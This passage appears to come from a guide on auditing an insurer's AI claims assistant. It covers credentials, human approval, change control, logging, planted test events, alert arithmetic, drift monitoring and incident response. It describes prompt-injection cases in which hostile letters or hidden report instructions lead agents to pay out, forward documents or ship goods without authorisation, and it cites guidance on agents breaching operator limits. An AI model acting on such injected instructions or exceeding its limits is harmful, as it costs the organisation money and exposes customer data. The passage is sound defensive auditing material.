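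The assessor asks for a list of every account that can affect the assistant or its tools, with each account's owner, permissions and date of last use, and compares the owners with a list of people who have left the organisation. To test the assistant's own account, the assessor bypasses the model and uses the assistant's credentials directly, in a test environment with the same permissions as production. They request €501 from the payment service and query the claims database for the file of a customer outside the conversation. The test passes only if the payment service and the database reject these requests themselves, because a manipulated model can ignore its prompt.

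The database is the more likely of the two to fail. Because the assistant serves every customer, the developers may have let its account read every claim and left the model to pick the right one. A safer design has the application identify the customer and pass that identity to the database, which then returns only that customer's claims.

People's accounts need thought too. Someone who can edit the prompt can affect 12,000 conversations a month, even if their job title is "content editor" and IT has never treated them as an administrator. The inventory lists a central identity provider (draft 5.1.1), which lets the insurer close the access of someone who leaves in one place. It also lists multi-factor authentication for high-risk operations (draft 5.1.2), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Changing the prompt or a tool's limit should count as high-risk.

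To check the agent's credential rotation under OWASP's v1.0-C9.4.3, the assessor should ask for the dates of the last two rotations and then try the old credential. Sometimes it still works because the team issued a new one without cancelling the old one.

### Human approval

The assessor can submit a dummy claim for €600 to check whether the system holds the payment for a claims handler. Attackers may look for a way around the threshold, so the assessor should also try claiming €900 in two payments of €450. If the software checks each payment separately, both will go through, and the insurer also needs a limit per claim. The assessor can also change the bank account after a handler approves a payment but before the money leaves. The approval should then lapse, because the handler approved payment to the original account.

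A person can also approve actions without really checking them. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that this happens when every agent action goes to a reviewer. It recommends pausing only for decisions where human judgement changes the outcome, and giving reviewers enough context to decide. It also recommends another route for approvals when the usual reviewer is away. That might have prevented the trouble at the first insurer, where a script released payments during the August holidays.

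AWS recommends logging who approved each action and when. An assessor can use those times to check whether handlers are reviewing claims before approving them. A handler who released 90 payments in an hour spent an average of 40 seconds on each, too little to read a claim file. With a manager's agreement, the assessor can also put ten plainly false dummy claims into the queue and count how many the handlers refuse.

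The assessor should also sit beside a handler and check that the screen shows the customer's original letter as well as the assistant's summary of the claim. If it shows only the summary, the handler may be relying on the component that an attacker has manipulated.

### The origin of models and components

The insurer rents its main model, but it probably runs other components itself, such as open-source libraries, a small model that filters messages and another that helps search the policy documents. Someone could have tampered with any of these before they reached the insurer. Chapter 6 of AISVS covers the supply chain for models, and HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, has a separate requirement for verifying the origin and integrity of AI assets.

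Draft 3.1.1 calls for an inventory of all deployed models and a machine-readable bill of materials, which lists a system's components. The assessor compares this list with the files on the server. Small models are easy to leave out because many teams produce these lists with tools built for software libraries.

Draft 3.1.2 also requires each model file to carry a cryptographic signature, which the system checks at deployment and again when it loads the file. Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, and it stops matching if anyone alters the file. In the test environment, the assessor can change one character in the filter model's file and restart the system, which should reject the file. If the system loads it, the team may have checked the signature only when it downloaded the model.

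A valid signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. The issuer may still have signed a bad model, so the insurer also has to test the model. The insurer cannot check a signature on the rented model, because the files never leave the provider. For that model, the insurer can only record the identifier that the provider returns with each reply.

### What counts as a change

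Most change procedures were designed for code. A developer edits it, a colleague reviews the edit, the tests run and someone approves the release. But an agent's behaviour depends on much more than code. The Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber security and signals intelligence agency, says that agentic systems based on language models combine the model with external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. At the insurer, people in several departments can change what the assistant does without editing the code.

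| What changes | Example | Why the change procedure may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider's new model follows instructions hidden in letters more readily | The insurer has released nothing |
| System prompt | An editor adds "be generous with small claims" | It looks like a change of wording |
| Retrieval data | A policy document with the wrong excess enters the collection that the assistant searches | Staff regard it as ordinary document management |
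| Tool permissions | The payment limit rises from €500 to €800 | Finance makes the change under its own procedure |
| Filter settings | Support staff relax the filter after customers complain about blocked letters | Staff can do it with a slider on a settings page |

Small changes deserve attention because their effects are hard to predict. Under CM-4, NIST's outline warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour, and extends the impact analysis to cover this risk. This caution seems at least as necessary for a language model, where one sentence added to the prompt may affect thousands of decisions.

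Under CM-3, the organisation first decides which kinds of change it will control, so the assessor starts by asking for that decision and checking that it covers all five rows of the table. HITRUST lists change control over AI models separately from change control over agents, skills and plugins, and an insurer could easily have the first without the second. The controls can be lighter for some changes than for others. Correcting a telephone number in a policy document might need only an automatic test run, whereas a new payment tool should go back to whoever authorised the system.

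Draft 3.2.3 specifies a record for each model change. The record should be impossible to alter and should contain the time, the authenticated identity of the person or system that made the change, the type of change, the state before and after, the services affected and the model's identifier. The requirement covers only models, but the same fields would work for the rest of the table with little modification.

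Draft 3.2.4 adds that a failed test must block deployment unless someone appointed in advance overrides the block and gives a written business reason. This is a Level 3 requirement, so it wouldn't bind an insurer that had chosen Level 2 for everything except the agent chapter. The assessor should still ask how often the team released a version that had failed its tests, because a team that doesn't know probably has no working block.

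### When the provider changes the model

The application requests a model by name. If it uses a general name, such as one ending in "latest", the provider can switch that name to a different model. Nobody at the insurer has edited or released anything, so nobody opens a change record, runs the tests or gives approval. The insurer may follow its procedure and still have an untested model answering customers.

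Requesting a fixed version reduces the problem, although the provider may still send some requests to a fallback model at busy times or alter the filters and computing set-up around the same model. OWASP's draft has four requirements for models that someone else hosts:

- The organisation keeps an inventory of the hosted models it depends on, including any fallback and routing arrangements (draft 3.5.1).
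- A change of model, version or routing triggers a new security evaluation before the organisation continues to use it for high-risk work (draft 3.5.2).
- Logs record the exact identifier that the provider returned, or record that it gave none (draft 3.5.3).
- At Level 3, the system stops or asks for explicit approval if the provider reveals too little about the model or its changes (draft 3.5.4).

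The logged identifiers offer a quick and effective way to check whether the insurer recorded and tested each model change. The assessor lists each identifier in six months of logs, with the date it first appeared, and looks for a matching change record and test result. Suppose a new identifier appears on 14 July and the insurer first tested that model on 2 August. The assistant ran on an untested model for 19 days and about 7,600 conversations. The assessor could not see this if the application logged only the model name it requested, because that name never changed.

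Some updates leave the identifier unchanged too. The insurer can catch a few of these by sending the same test letters every week and comparing the results, but a small set of letters could easily miss a subtle change. It would be better for the supply contract to require the provider to give notice of updates.

### Rolling back

When a change goes wrong, the insurer needs to return to the previous version quickly. Draft 3.3.2 requires a gradual release, which might start with a small share of customers, and an automatic return to the previous version if errors or filter alerts exceed an agreed threshold. Draft 3.3.3 requires rollback to restore the model, its configuration and its dependencies together.

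The assessor asks the team to roll the system back in the test environment, times the rollback and compares every setting with the earlier baseline. Teams often restore the prompt but forget the document collection or the tool permissions that changed with it. The insurer then has an untested combination of an old prompt and new tools.

The provider may also have withdrawn the old model. The plan then needs an alternative, such as switching off the payment tool and sending all claims to handlers. A rollback cannot recover payments the assistant has already made, which is one reason to start with few customers.

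### Four incomplete records out of 25

The insurer's change log for the assistant contains 400 records from the past year. Company policy requires every change to have an approval and a test result before release. The assessor draws 25 records at random and finds both in 21 of them. Two edits to the prompt have no test result, a change to the filter has no approval, and a change that gave the assistant access to a new payment function has neither.

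Four out of 25 is 16%, but another random sample would probably give a different figure. The Wilson method gives a range for the true rate and works better on small samples than the usual textbook formula:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.16, *n* is 25 and *z* is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. This gives a range of about 6% to 35%, or roughly 26 to 139 of the 400 records.

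The assessor's sample can't rule out that only 10% of the insurer's records are incomplete, but a rate of 5% is hard to believe. A sample of 25 would contain four or more incomplete records by chance about 24% of the time if the true rate were 10%, but only about 3% of the time if it were 5%.

The assessor may conclude that change control did not operate consistently during the year. The four changes that did not comply are enough to support this without a statistical estimate, because the policy covers every change. The finding could read: "In 4 of 25 randomly selected change records, the insurer could not show an approval, a test result, or both." It would be wrong to write that 16% of changes went ahead without approval, since two of the four had been approved. The missing records also don't show that the changes were harmful, since the team may have tested the new prompts and lost the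 results.

The sample came from the change log, so it also leaves out unrecorded changes, such as the provider's new model in July. The true proportion of changes made without proper approval and testing could therefore be above the range.

The assessor should next ask whether evidence for the four changes exists elsewhere, such as a message approving the filter change or a results file on the test server, and should accept only evidence that dates from before the release. An old message may show that a manager approved the change, but the record would still be incomplete. If the changes are still live, the insurer should run the missing tests now, starting with the payment function because it can cost the most money.

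The assessor then looks for a pattern. If the same developer made three of the four changes, or if all four happened in one busy week, it makes sense to read every other record from that developer or that week. Changes to tool permissions are probably rare enough to check in full. A second random sample of 25 would narrow the range but do little to explain the failures, and even if it turned up no new ones, the first four would still count.

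The assessor's most useful request may be for a list of changes from a source other than the change log. The code repository, the cloud provider's activity records and the model identifiers in the application's logs all contain evidence of what people changed. The assessor compares this evidence with the 400 records. If it shows 460 changes, at least 60 bypassed the procedure entirely, which would be a more serious problem than four incomplete records.

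## Checking whether misuse and failure would be noticed

Counting unrecorded changes from the application's logs works only if those logs are complete. The insurer also relies on these logs to detect misuse of the assistant, because someone has to read the conversation behind a fraudulent €480 payment to tell it from a legitimate one.

The assessor needs to know whether the system records the event, whether the record raises an alert, whether a person acts on the alert in time, and whether an investigator could reconstruct the event weeks later. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. At the first insurer, the payments that a script released in August were all on record, but nobody noticed them until the assessor drew a sample.

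Ordinary security data seldom reveals such failures. OWASP's *A09:2021* (2021), an entry in its list of the ten main risks to web applications, describes logging and monitoring as hard to test. Testers often have to interview people, or ask whether anyone detected the attacks during a penetration test. OWASP also notes that the category has little data in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, or CVSS, the usual system for scoring their severity. This is probably because the catalogue lists flaws in products, whereas a missing alert is usually one organisation's own omission. A scanner that checks the insurer's software against the catalogue won't report that nobody reads the logs. The 2025 list renames the category "Logging & Alerting Failures", according to MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A09:2025*.

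There is also less agreement on what good monitoring looks like for AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with specialists from government, industry and academia. Participants described a lack of standards to monitor against, and one said the plan was unclear once a monitor had detected an anomaly. The study gathered opinions and did not measure how often monitoring fails, so it is better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of how many systems go unmonitored.

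### What the log should hold

The last chapter of AISVS, OWASP's technical standard, covers monitoring and logging. It is chapter 12 in version 1.0, but drafts numbered it 13 until June 2026. *C13 Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*, a draft from March, lists the basic facts to log about each interaction, including the time, user, session, model version, prompt version and filter decisions. On 19 June OWASP accepted *feat(C12): consolidate logging requirements from all chapters into C12*, a change by Rico Komenda (2026), one of the project's leaders. It moved 12 logging requirements, several of them about agents, from other chapters into this one. Together, the draft and the additions give an assessor a good list of logging requirements for the claims assistant.

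| What to log | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Time, user and session | Who wrote to the assistant, and which messages belong together |
| Model identifier and prompt version | Which version answered, and which other customers got the same one |
| Filter decision and confidence score | Whether a filter flagged the message, and how strongly |
| Documents retrieved | Which policy text or letter went into the model's input |
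| Tool call, with its parameters and result | What the assistant tried to do, and whether it succeeded |
| Agent's identity and the authorisation decision | Which account acted, and whether the other system allowed it |
| Use of the off switch or an override | Who stopped the assistant or overruled it, and when |

Teams that come from ordinary software are most likely to leave the retrieved documents out of their records. Microsoft gives the example of an email agent that an attacker manipulates into forwarding sensitive documents to outsiders. The usual health measures stay normal because nothing has crashed or returned an error. Without a record of what entered the agent's context, and from where, nobody can detect the compromise or work out afterwards how it happened. The claims assistant could fail in the same way while the payment service reports a valid, prompt payment from the right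 account.

The log also has to connect the events. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), an early draft at the IETF, the internet standards body, proposes audit records that let someone trace an action back to what the user wanted. The draft notes that existing logs often capture isolated events without consistently showing who delegated a task or what they had authorised. Suppose a customer asks when a claim will be settled and the assistant pays out €480. The payment log looks normal, and the problem appears only when someone compares it with the conversation and finds that the customer never asked for money.

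The insurer's website, application, payment service and mail server each keep separate logs, and workshop participants reported difficulty with logging across distributed systems like this. To test whether the logs can be linked, the assessor picks a payment from the bank ledger and traces it back to the customer's first message. This usually requires synchronized clocks and a reference number shared by all the systems.

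The assessor can check whether the log is complete by comparing it with the model provider's invoice. If the provider billed the insurer for 61,000 requests in September and the application logged 58,000, about 3,000 need an explanation. Some may be automatic retries, and others may come from a developer's test page that uses the live key and bypasses the log. *Critical AI Security Guidelines* advises against unmonitored access to an AI system unless absolutely necessary.

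### Whether to keep what customers write

The March draft tells organisations to log these facts without the text of prompts and responses by default (draft 13.1.1). They may log the full text only after detecting a security-relevant event, such as a filter flagging a message, or where explicit user consent and a documented legal basis require it (draft 13.1.8). HITRUST requires the exact input and output of every request to be logged, so an insurer can't fully meet both. The assessor should check whether version 1.0 kept the draft's rule, since OWASP was still rearranging the chapter in June.

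There are good reasons both for and against logging the full text of letters. Customers write to an insurer about injuries, illnesses and bank accounts, and a full log would copy all of it to a place that engineers search every day. But without the text, an investigator may know that a filter passed a letter but not what it said. The draft's exception preserves only the text of attacks that a filter caught, so the investigator would still lack the text they most need, that of an attack every filter missed.

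The insurer already keeps letters in the claim file, so the log may need only a reference to each letter and a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the text. An investigator can recalculate the hash from the filed letter, and if the two match, that letter is the one the model received.

Chat messages may have no such second copy, so the insurer could keep their full text for 30 days in a separate encrypted store that two people must open together. That departs from the draft's default, so the insurer should record its legal basis and who approved it. The engineering is easier than these decisions. For example, Cloudflare lets customers of its AI gateway turn off text storage for a single request and still log the model, token counts, cost and duration.

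A log without text is not necessarily anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from research on agents that timestamps and details of someone's activity could be enough to identify them. Access to such a log therefore still needs limits.

If the insurer does store text, draft 13.1.4 calls for software to mask personal data and passwords first. To test this, the assessor sends a message containing an invented name, a dummy account number and a description of a back injury, then searches every log for all three. The error logs need particular attention because developers often have the application log the whole request when something fails. Masking software tends to detect account numbers, which have a fixed format, more reliably than descriptions of injuries.

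### Protecting the logs and deciding how long to keep them

Anyone who can delete a log entry can hide a mistake. The draft's Level 1 requirements include encryption, access limits and backups, and Level 2 adds protection against alteration, such as cryptographic signatures. GovTech Singapore's *Logging and Monitoring*, a set of controls for government systems, requires organisations to store logs in a different system or component from the one that produced them, so an intruder who takes over the application can't easily erase the evidence. With permission, the assessor can log in as an administrator of the claims application and try to change a dummy entry in the stored log. The attempt should fail and ideally raise an alert.

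How long to keep logs depends on how long problems take to surface. If the finance department reconciles claims payments once a year and the insurer deletes logs after 90 days, the logs will often be gone by the time anyone asks about a payment. But data protection law requires the insurer not to keep personal data longer than it needs to. A reasonable compromise is to keep different records for different periods, such as 15 months for the basic facts and 30 days for chat text. The assessor should request the complete record of a payment from ten months ago, and also search for chat text from two months ago, which should no longer exist.

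The EU AI Act requires logging for systems it classifies as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text as amended in July. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Providers must retain the logs that are under their control, and the original 2024 text set the minimum retention period at six months. Their instructions must also describe, where relevant, how the organisation using the system can collect, store and interpret the logs.

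None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amending law, which took effect on 27 July according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed them. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A system already in use when the rules start to apply will be covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

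The claims assistant may never come under Article 12. The Act's high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and an assistant that answers questions and pays small claims does neither. If its logs are poor, the assessor should report that against the insurer's own policy or AISVS. Article 12 could apply if the insurer later used the assistant to help set health premiums.

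### Planting harmless events

Interviews and documents can show that the insurer intends to notice misuse. To find out whether it does, the assessor can cause some harmless events and see what happens.

The assessor first agrees the plan with a manager outside the monitoring team, who can stop the exercise and can step in if someone is about to shut down the service or call the police. They also agree that an alert counts as handled if, within the insurer's target of 60 minutes, an analyst has opened it, found the conversation or account involved and decided what to do. The analysts don't know when the exercise will run. Over two weeks, including nights and a weekend, the assessor plants 40 events of four kinds and notes the exact time of each.

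| Planted event | Planted | Logged | Raised an alert | Handled within 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy letter with a well-known hostile instruction | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Request to pay more than €500 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Request for another customer's dummy claim | 10 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Edit to a prompt that no customer uses | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **All events** | **40** | **38 (95%)** | **22 (55%)** | **14 (35%)** |

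The insurer logs 95% of security events, but its staff dealt with only 35% of them in time. The largest drop was between logging and alerting, where 16 logged events triggered no alert. Half of those were edits to the prompt, for which nobody had written an alert rule. Adding one would take little work and is worth doing soon, since a single bad edit could affect every customer.

Eight events raised alerts that nobody handled in time. Six of these came at night or at the weekend, when no analyst was on duty. A better detector wouldn't help, so the insurer has to pay for analysts to work nights and weekends, set the payment tool to pause automatically when such an alert arrives out of hours, or accept the delay and record who accepted it. How well the analysts respond to an alert is a matter for the incident plan.

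All the percentages are out of the 40 planted events. A manager might prefer to report that analysts handled 14 of 22 alerts in time, or 64%, which is a fair measure of their speed but leaves out every event they never heard about. The 35% does not estimate the insurer's chance of catching a real attack, because the assessor chose the events and real attackers may behave quite differently.

To see whether the records support an investigation, the assessor gives the dates and times of five logged events to an investigator who didn't know about the exercise and asks for a written account of each. The assessor then compares the accounts with the notes made at the time. If the investigator can name the customer and the tool in every case but can't tell which documents the assistant retrieved, the insurer knows to add a field for retrieved documents to the log.

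Customers and claims handlers also notice failures, often before any software detects them. The assessor can send a dummy complaint about a wrong answer and check whether it reaches the team that runs the assistant. Inspectors found no such feedback loop at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Pop-up surveys are a poor substitute. One participant in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore them, or to answer only when unhappy.

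### Why most alerts are false

Nine of the ten hostile letters raised an alert. A detector's usefulness also depends on how often it flags harmless messages and how rare attacks are.

Suppose 6 of the month's 12,000 conversations are real attacks. The detector flags 90% of attacks (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations.

Attacks flagged: 6 × 0.90 = 5.4

Harmless conversations flagged: 11,994 × 0.01 ≈ 119.9

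Share of alerts that are real: 5.4 / (5.4 + 119.9) ≈ 4.3%

The analysts get about 125 alerts a month, and about 1 in 23 is for a real attack. The detector works, but harmless conversations outnumber attacks by about 2,000 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more alerts than the attacks do.

A supplier could describe this detector as 99% accurate, because it classifies about 99% of conversations correctly. But a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.95% accurate. The assessor should therefore ask for the sensitivity and the false alarm rate separately, measured on messages like the insurer's own.

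Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few attacks. With perfect sensitivity, the insurer would still get 126 alerts, about 1 in 21 of them real. If it kept sensitivity at 90% and cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, it would get about 17 alerts, and nearly a third would be real.

At 15 minutes each, 125 alerts take about 31 hours a month, which one analyst can manage alongside other work. Boredom may be the bigger danger. After a few weeks of alerts that are almost all false, an analyst may start closing them unread. The assessor can check how long each alert stayed open and have a second analyst review a random sample of those marked harmless. It also makes sense for analysts to look first at alerts from conversations that led to a payment or an email, where a mistake would do the most harm.

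The insurer doesn't know any of these inputs exactly. For the ten planted letters, the Wilson method used for the change records gives a sensitivity range of about 60% to 98%, assuming the letters resemble real attacks. The number of attacks is harder to estimate, because the insurer can't count attacks that nobody noticed. With one attack a month instead of six, only about 1 alert in 134 would be real.

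Reading more transcripts at random is a poor way to find attacks the detector missed. At 90% sensitivity, the detector misses about seven a year. If one of them is among this month's roughly 11,875 unflagged conversations, a random sample of 299 has a 2.5% chance of including it. A sample that reviewers choose using their judgment is more likely to include it.

### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that makes earlier test results unreliable. It can cause failures without an attacker or any single bad event. For example, customers might start sending photographs of handwritten notes, or a change in policy wording might lead the assistant to pay claims it used to refer to a handler.

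A working drift control has a baseline, a measure, a threshold and an owner. At the insurer, the baseline is 30%, the share of conversations in which the assistant paid the customer during the month after its approved tests. The measure is the same share, which software calculates every week. An alert goes out if it falls below 27% or rises above 33%. With about 2,770 conversations a week, chance alone would trigger an alert less than once in a thousand weeks. The owner is the head of claims, who has two working days to find the cause and the authority to switch off the payment tool.

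Organisations often lack performance baselines and thresholds that trigger a review. Participants in NIST's workshops asked whether anyone had established such baselines, and pointed to the need for such thresholds. At Level 2, the March draft of AISVS would require organisations to document their baselines and keep earlier versions (draft 13.6.6), and to set up an automatic alert for when performance crosses a set threshold (draft 13.3.2).

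Even a sensible threshold misses a lot. Suppose that travel claims make up a tenth of conversations and the assistant starts paying 50% of them, up from 30%. The overall payment rate rises only to 32%, so no alert goes out. Measuring each type of claim separately would catch this but raise more false alarms. The six attacks a month would also go unnoticed, since six extra payments raise the overall rate by only 0.05 percentage points.

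Slow drift can go unnoticed if the team keeps updating the baseline. If each month's figure becomes the next month's baseline, the share of paid conversations can rise by two points a month, from 30% to 42% in six months, without ever crossing the threshold. The assessor should compare the latest figure with the one from the original tests.

The payment rate also can't show whether the payments were correct, since the assistant could pay the wrong 30% of customers. To measure correctness, somebody has to decide what the right answer was, and Rao and colleagues cite research which found that such answers are often late, costly or unavailable once a system is in use. The insurer could have handlers decide 100 random claims a month without seeing what the assistant did, and compare the results. That would reveal a large drop in quality within a month or two, but a small one could take much longer.

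How quickly the figure changes is a clue to the cause. If it creeps up over a year, customers or policies may have changed. A jump on the day a new model identifier appears in the logs suggests that the provider's update was the cause. If neither the change records nor the logs explain a jump, someone may have tampered with the system. Draft 13.3.5, a Level 3 requirement, therefore calls for sudden, unexplained drift to be escalated to the security team. At many companies, drift alerts go only to data scientists, who may spend days looking for a statistical cause.

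To check that the control works, the assessor asks when the figure last crossed the threshold and what the head of claims did about it. If the figure has never crossed it, the team can feed a week of made-up data with a payment rate of 36% into a test copy of the monitoring software that still sends alerts to the usual address. The alert should reach the head of claims, but it may instead go to the shared mailbox of the project team that built the assistant, even though that team disbanded in the spring.

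## Checking readiness for incidents

Whoever opens an alert about the claims assistant has to work out whether it is an incident, who can stop the system and what to save before anything changes. The insurer almost certainly has an incident plan for its computers. The assessor needs to check whether that plan would help when the assistant itself is the problem.

### Why the ordinary plan may not fit

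A typical security plan is written for intrusions. Staff disconnect the machine that the intruder reached, fix the vulnerability and restore a clean backup. But if somebody files a policy document with the wrong excess (the part of a loss that customers pay themselves), an insurer's AI assistant could start overpaying small claims. With no intruder to remove or compromised machine to disconnect, the plan would not stop the overpayments.

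AI failures without an attacker seem to be common. Brennen reports in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) that 95% of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 involved no attacker. The cases came from public media reports, which may leave out attacks that succeeded unnoticed, and they predate assistants that can make payments. The share could well be lower today, but a response plan triggered only by break-ins would still miss many incidents.

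The cause may also lie with a supplier. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes an invented company whose AI agent reads a report containing hidden instructions and ships goods without authorisation. When the company asks its suppliers what happened, the developer says the model is normal, the provider says the command was unexpected, and the investigation gets no further.

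Restoring a backup is also less reliable. If someone filed the wrong policy document last week, last night's backup of the document collection contains it, and the old model may no longer be available. Responders can't prove a fix by replaying the fault once, which Microsoft describes as the traditional method, because a model's answers vary.

NIST published the third revision of SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, in 2025. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) describes it as guidance for cybersecurity incidents, so an insurer could follow all of it and still have no procedure for the overpayments.

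NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), also known as IR 8621, records the views of more than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere who met in May. In a passage that MeriTalk quotes, the report warns that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. Participants feared that agents might fail faster than people can react. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they also doubted that isolating one machine would stop an agent with access to several services, and noted that suppliers may control the records investigators need.

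NIST plans to update SP 800-61. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, including the overpayments. As MeriTalk notes, NIST has set no deadlines, so for now the insurer has to write that part of its plan itself.

### Defining an incident and its severity

At the May workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories of incident. In an AI cybersecurity incident, someone compromises the security of an AI system. In an AI-induced incident, the use or malfunction of AI causes harm without such a compromise. The distinction helps in assigning work later, but responders may not know in the first hour which kind of incident they have. For example, an overpayment looks the same on a bank statement whether it was caused by a hostile letter or a wrong document.

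According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits, without instruction from the operator or an attacker. By the same account, the guidance calls for work to resume only when leadership is satisfied with the risk.

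The insurer would probably do better with a definition that doesn't depend on who gave the instruction. Brennen defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's undesirable or unexpected behaviour directly or indirectly causes immediate or potential harm to people or property. This covers the overpayments, whatever their cause, and a wrong payment that a handler stops in time. The Japan AI Safety Institute's definition depends on whether the behaviour exceeded the risk tolerance of society or the organisation, which a duty analyst can hardly judge on a night shift.

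The plan also needs severity levels. The insurer's existing levels may rank incidents by how many machines were affected or records stolen, and the overpayments would score zero on either measure. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) suggests also considering how far the problem could spread, which regulators might be involved and how it affects customers. The insurer could assign its top level to losses above €50,000, any exposure of medical details, or ongoing harm from an unknown cause.

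The assessor can test the definition and the levels together by giving five short invented cases to three on-call staff and asking each person separately how serious each case is. If one calls the overpayments an emergency and another calls them a billing error, the wording needs revising.

### Who can stop the assistant

In the Coalition's example division of responsibilities, an incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, while an engineer does the technical work. The assessor checks that each role has a named person and a deputy, then phones them on a Saturday evening to see who answers.

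Whoever stops an AI system during an incident also has to accept the consequences for the business. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026) describes AWS customers who improvise during an incident and do more damage than the attacker, because nobody had worked out which parts of the business depended on the system. Saul recommends listing the options and their consequences beforehand, and deciding who can approve each option based on its effect on the business.

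The claims assistant makes payments in about 30% of its 12,000 monthly conversations, which is around 120 payments a day or five an hour. At normal volume, an hour's delay in switching off the payment tool therefore costs at most €2,500. Switching it off sends those 120 daily payments to claims handlers, who need about 30 working hours a day to process them at 15 minutes each. This is little enough extra work that the insurer could let any duty analyst switch the tool off and reserve the decision to restart it for the head of claims.

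The assessor then tries the switch in the test environment. Once the switch has been used, no payment should go out, including any already queued. The payment service should also be able to reject the assistant's credentials on its own, in case the fault is in the application that contains the switch. Saul warns that killing an agent can corrupt the systems that depend on it, so the assessor also looks for half-finished work. For example, the assistant may have marked a claim as paid and emailed the customer just before it lost access to the money.

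Another option is returning to an earlier version, which the assessor has already tested as part of change control. But this may not help until someone knows what went wrong, and Brennen says finding out can take weeks. She recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment that sets out what to do with the system in the meantime. At the insurer, handlers could take over the payments while the assistant kept answering questions. The Japan AI Safety Institute favours this kind of limited shutdown because it keeps more of the business running. But if the assistant is still reading the wrong policy document, it will keep quoting wrong amounts to customers.

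### Saving evidence and reaching suppliers

Repairs can destroy evidence. If an engineer corrects the policy document, the insurer may lose the version the assistant read. The plan should require engineers to copy the live prompt, settings and document collection before changing anything, and to record who holds the copies. If the insurer keeps chat text for only 30 days, someone also has to suspend deletion. The assessor can ask that person to show how, because a different team may control the setting.

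For each supplier, the assessor looks for a contact who can help outside office hours and a contract that requires the supplier to share its records. NIST's workshop participants wanted contracts to cover incident notifications, audit rights and evidence. The assessor can test the record-sharing requirement by asking the model provider for its record of one harmless request from the previous week and timing the reply.

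The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, adds the easily forgotten case of a supplier's internal test breaking into the customer's systems. It asks whether the customer's plan covers whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its own customers. The insurer may not hear about such a breach quickly. An executive at the security company Mitiga writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

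### Conditions for restarting

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends validating a system's performance, safety and compliance before redeploying it. The insurer has to turn this into specific tests, and it is easy to run too few because a model's answers vary.

Suppose a hostile letter produced a wrong payment on 3 of 20 attempts, or 15%. An engineer changes the prompt and sends the letter five more times, and nothing goes wrong. If the change had no effect and the true rate is 15%, five clean attempts would still happen 44% of the time:

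0.85^5 ≈ 0.44

It takes 19 clean attempts to bring this below 5%. Even then, the engineer has tested only one letter, and an attacker can reword it.

The plan should state how many attempts each test needs, who reviews the results, who approves the restart and what happens if nobody finds the cause. In that case, the head of claims might allow payments up to €100 for the first fortnight, with a handler checking each one, and sign a record of the remaining risk.

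### Running a tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an incident talk through an invented one while a facilitator gives them updates. Nobody touches a live system. In-Q-Tel, where Brennen works, runs 60-minute tabletop exercises on AI failures. Saul wants machine learning engineers and business owners in the room, so the insurer should invite the head of claims and someone from finance as well as its security staff, a lawyer and a press officer.

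The following exercise takes 75 minutes, plus time for discussion. The facilitator knows that a wrong policy document is causing the overpayments, but the group doesn't.

| Minute | News from the facilitator | What the group should do | Where it may stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Three customers have received €480 each for losses of about €80 | Declare an incident and set its level | Security staff see no break-in and call it a claims problem |
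| 10 | Finance finds 40 more overpayments | Switch off the payment tool | The head of claims is on a flight, and the deputy wants more proof |
| 25 | The provider replaced the model last Friday | Save the evidence and call the provider | The only contact is a salesperson, who says the model is fine |
| 40 | One overpayment is 29 days old | Look for an earlier cause and suspend the deletion of chat text | Everyone has already blamed the new model |
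| 55 | A reporter telephones | Decide what to tell customers, regulators and the press | The lawyer and the press officer wait for each other's draft |
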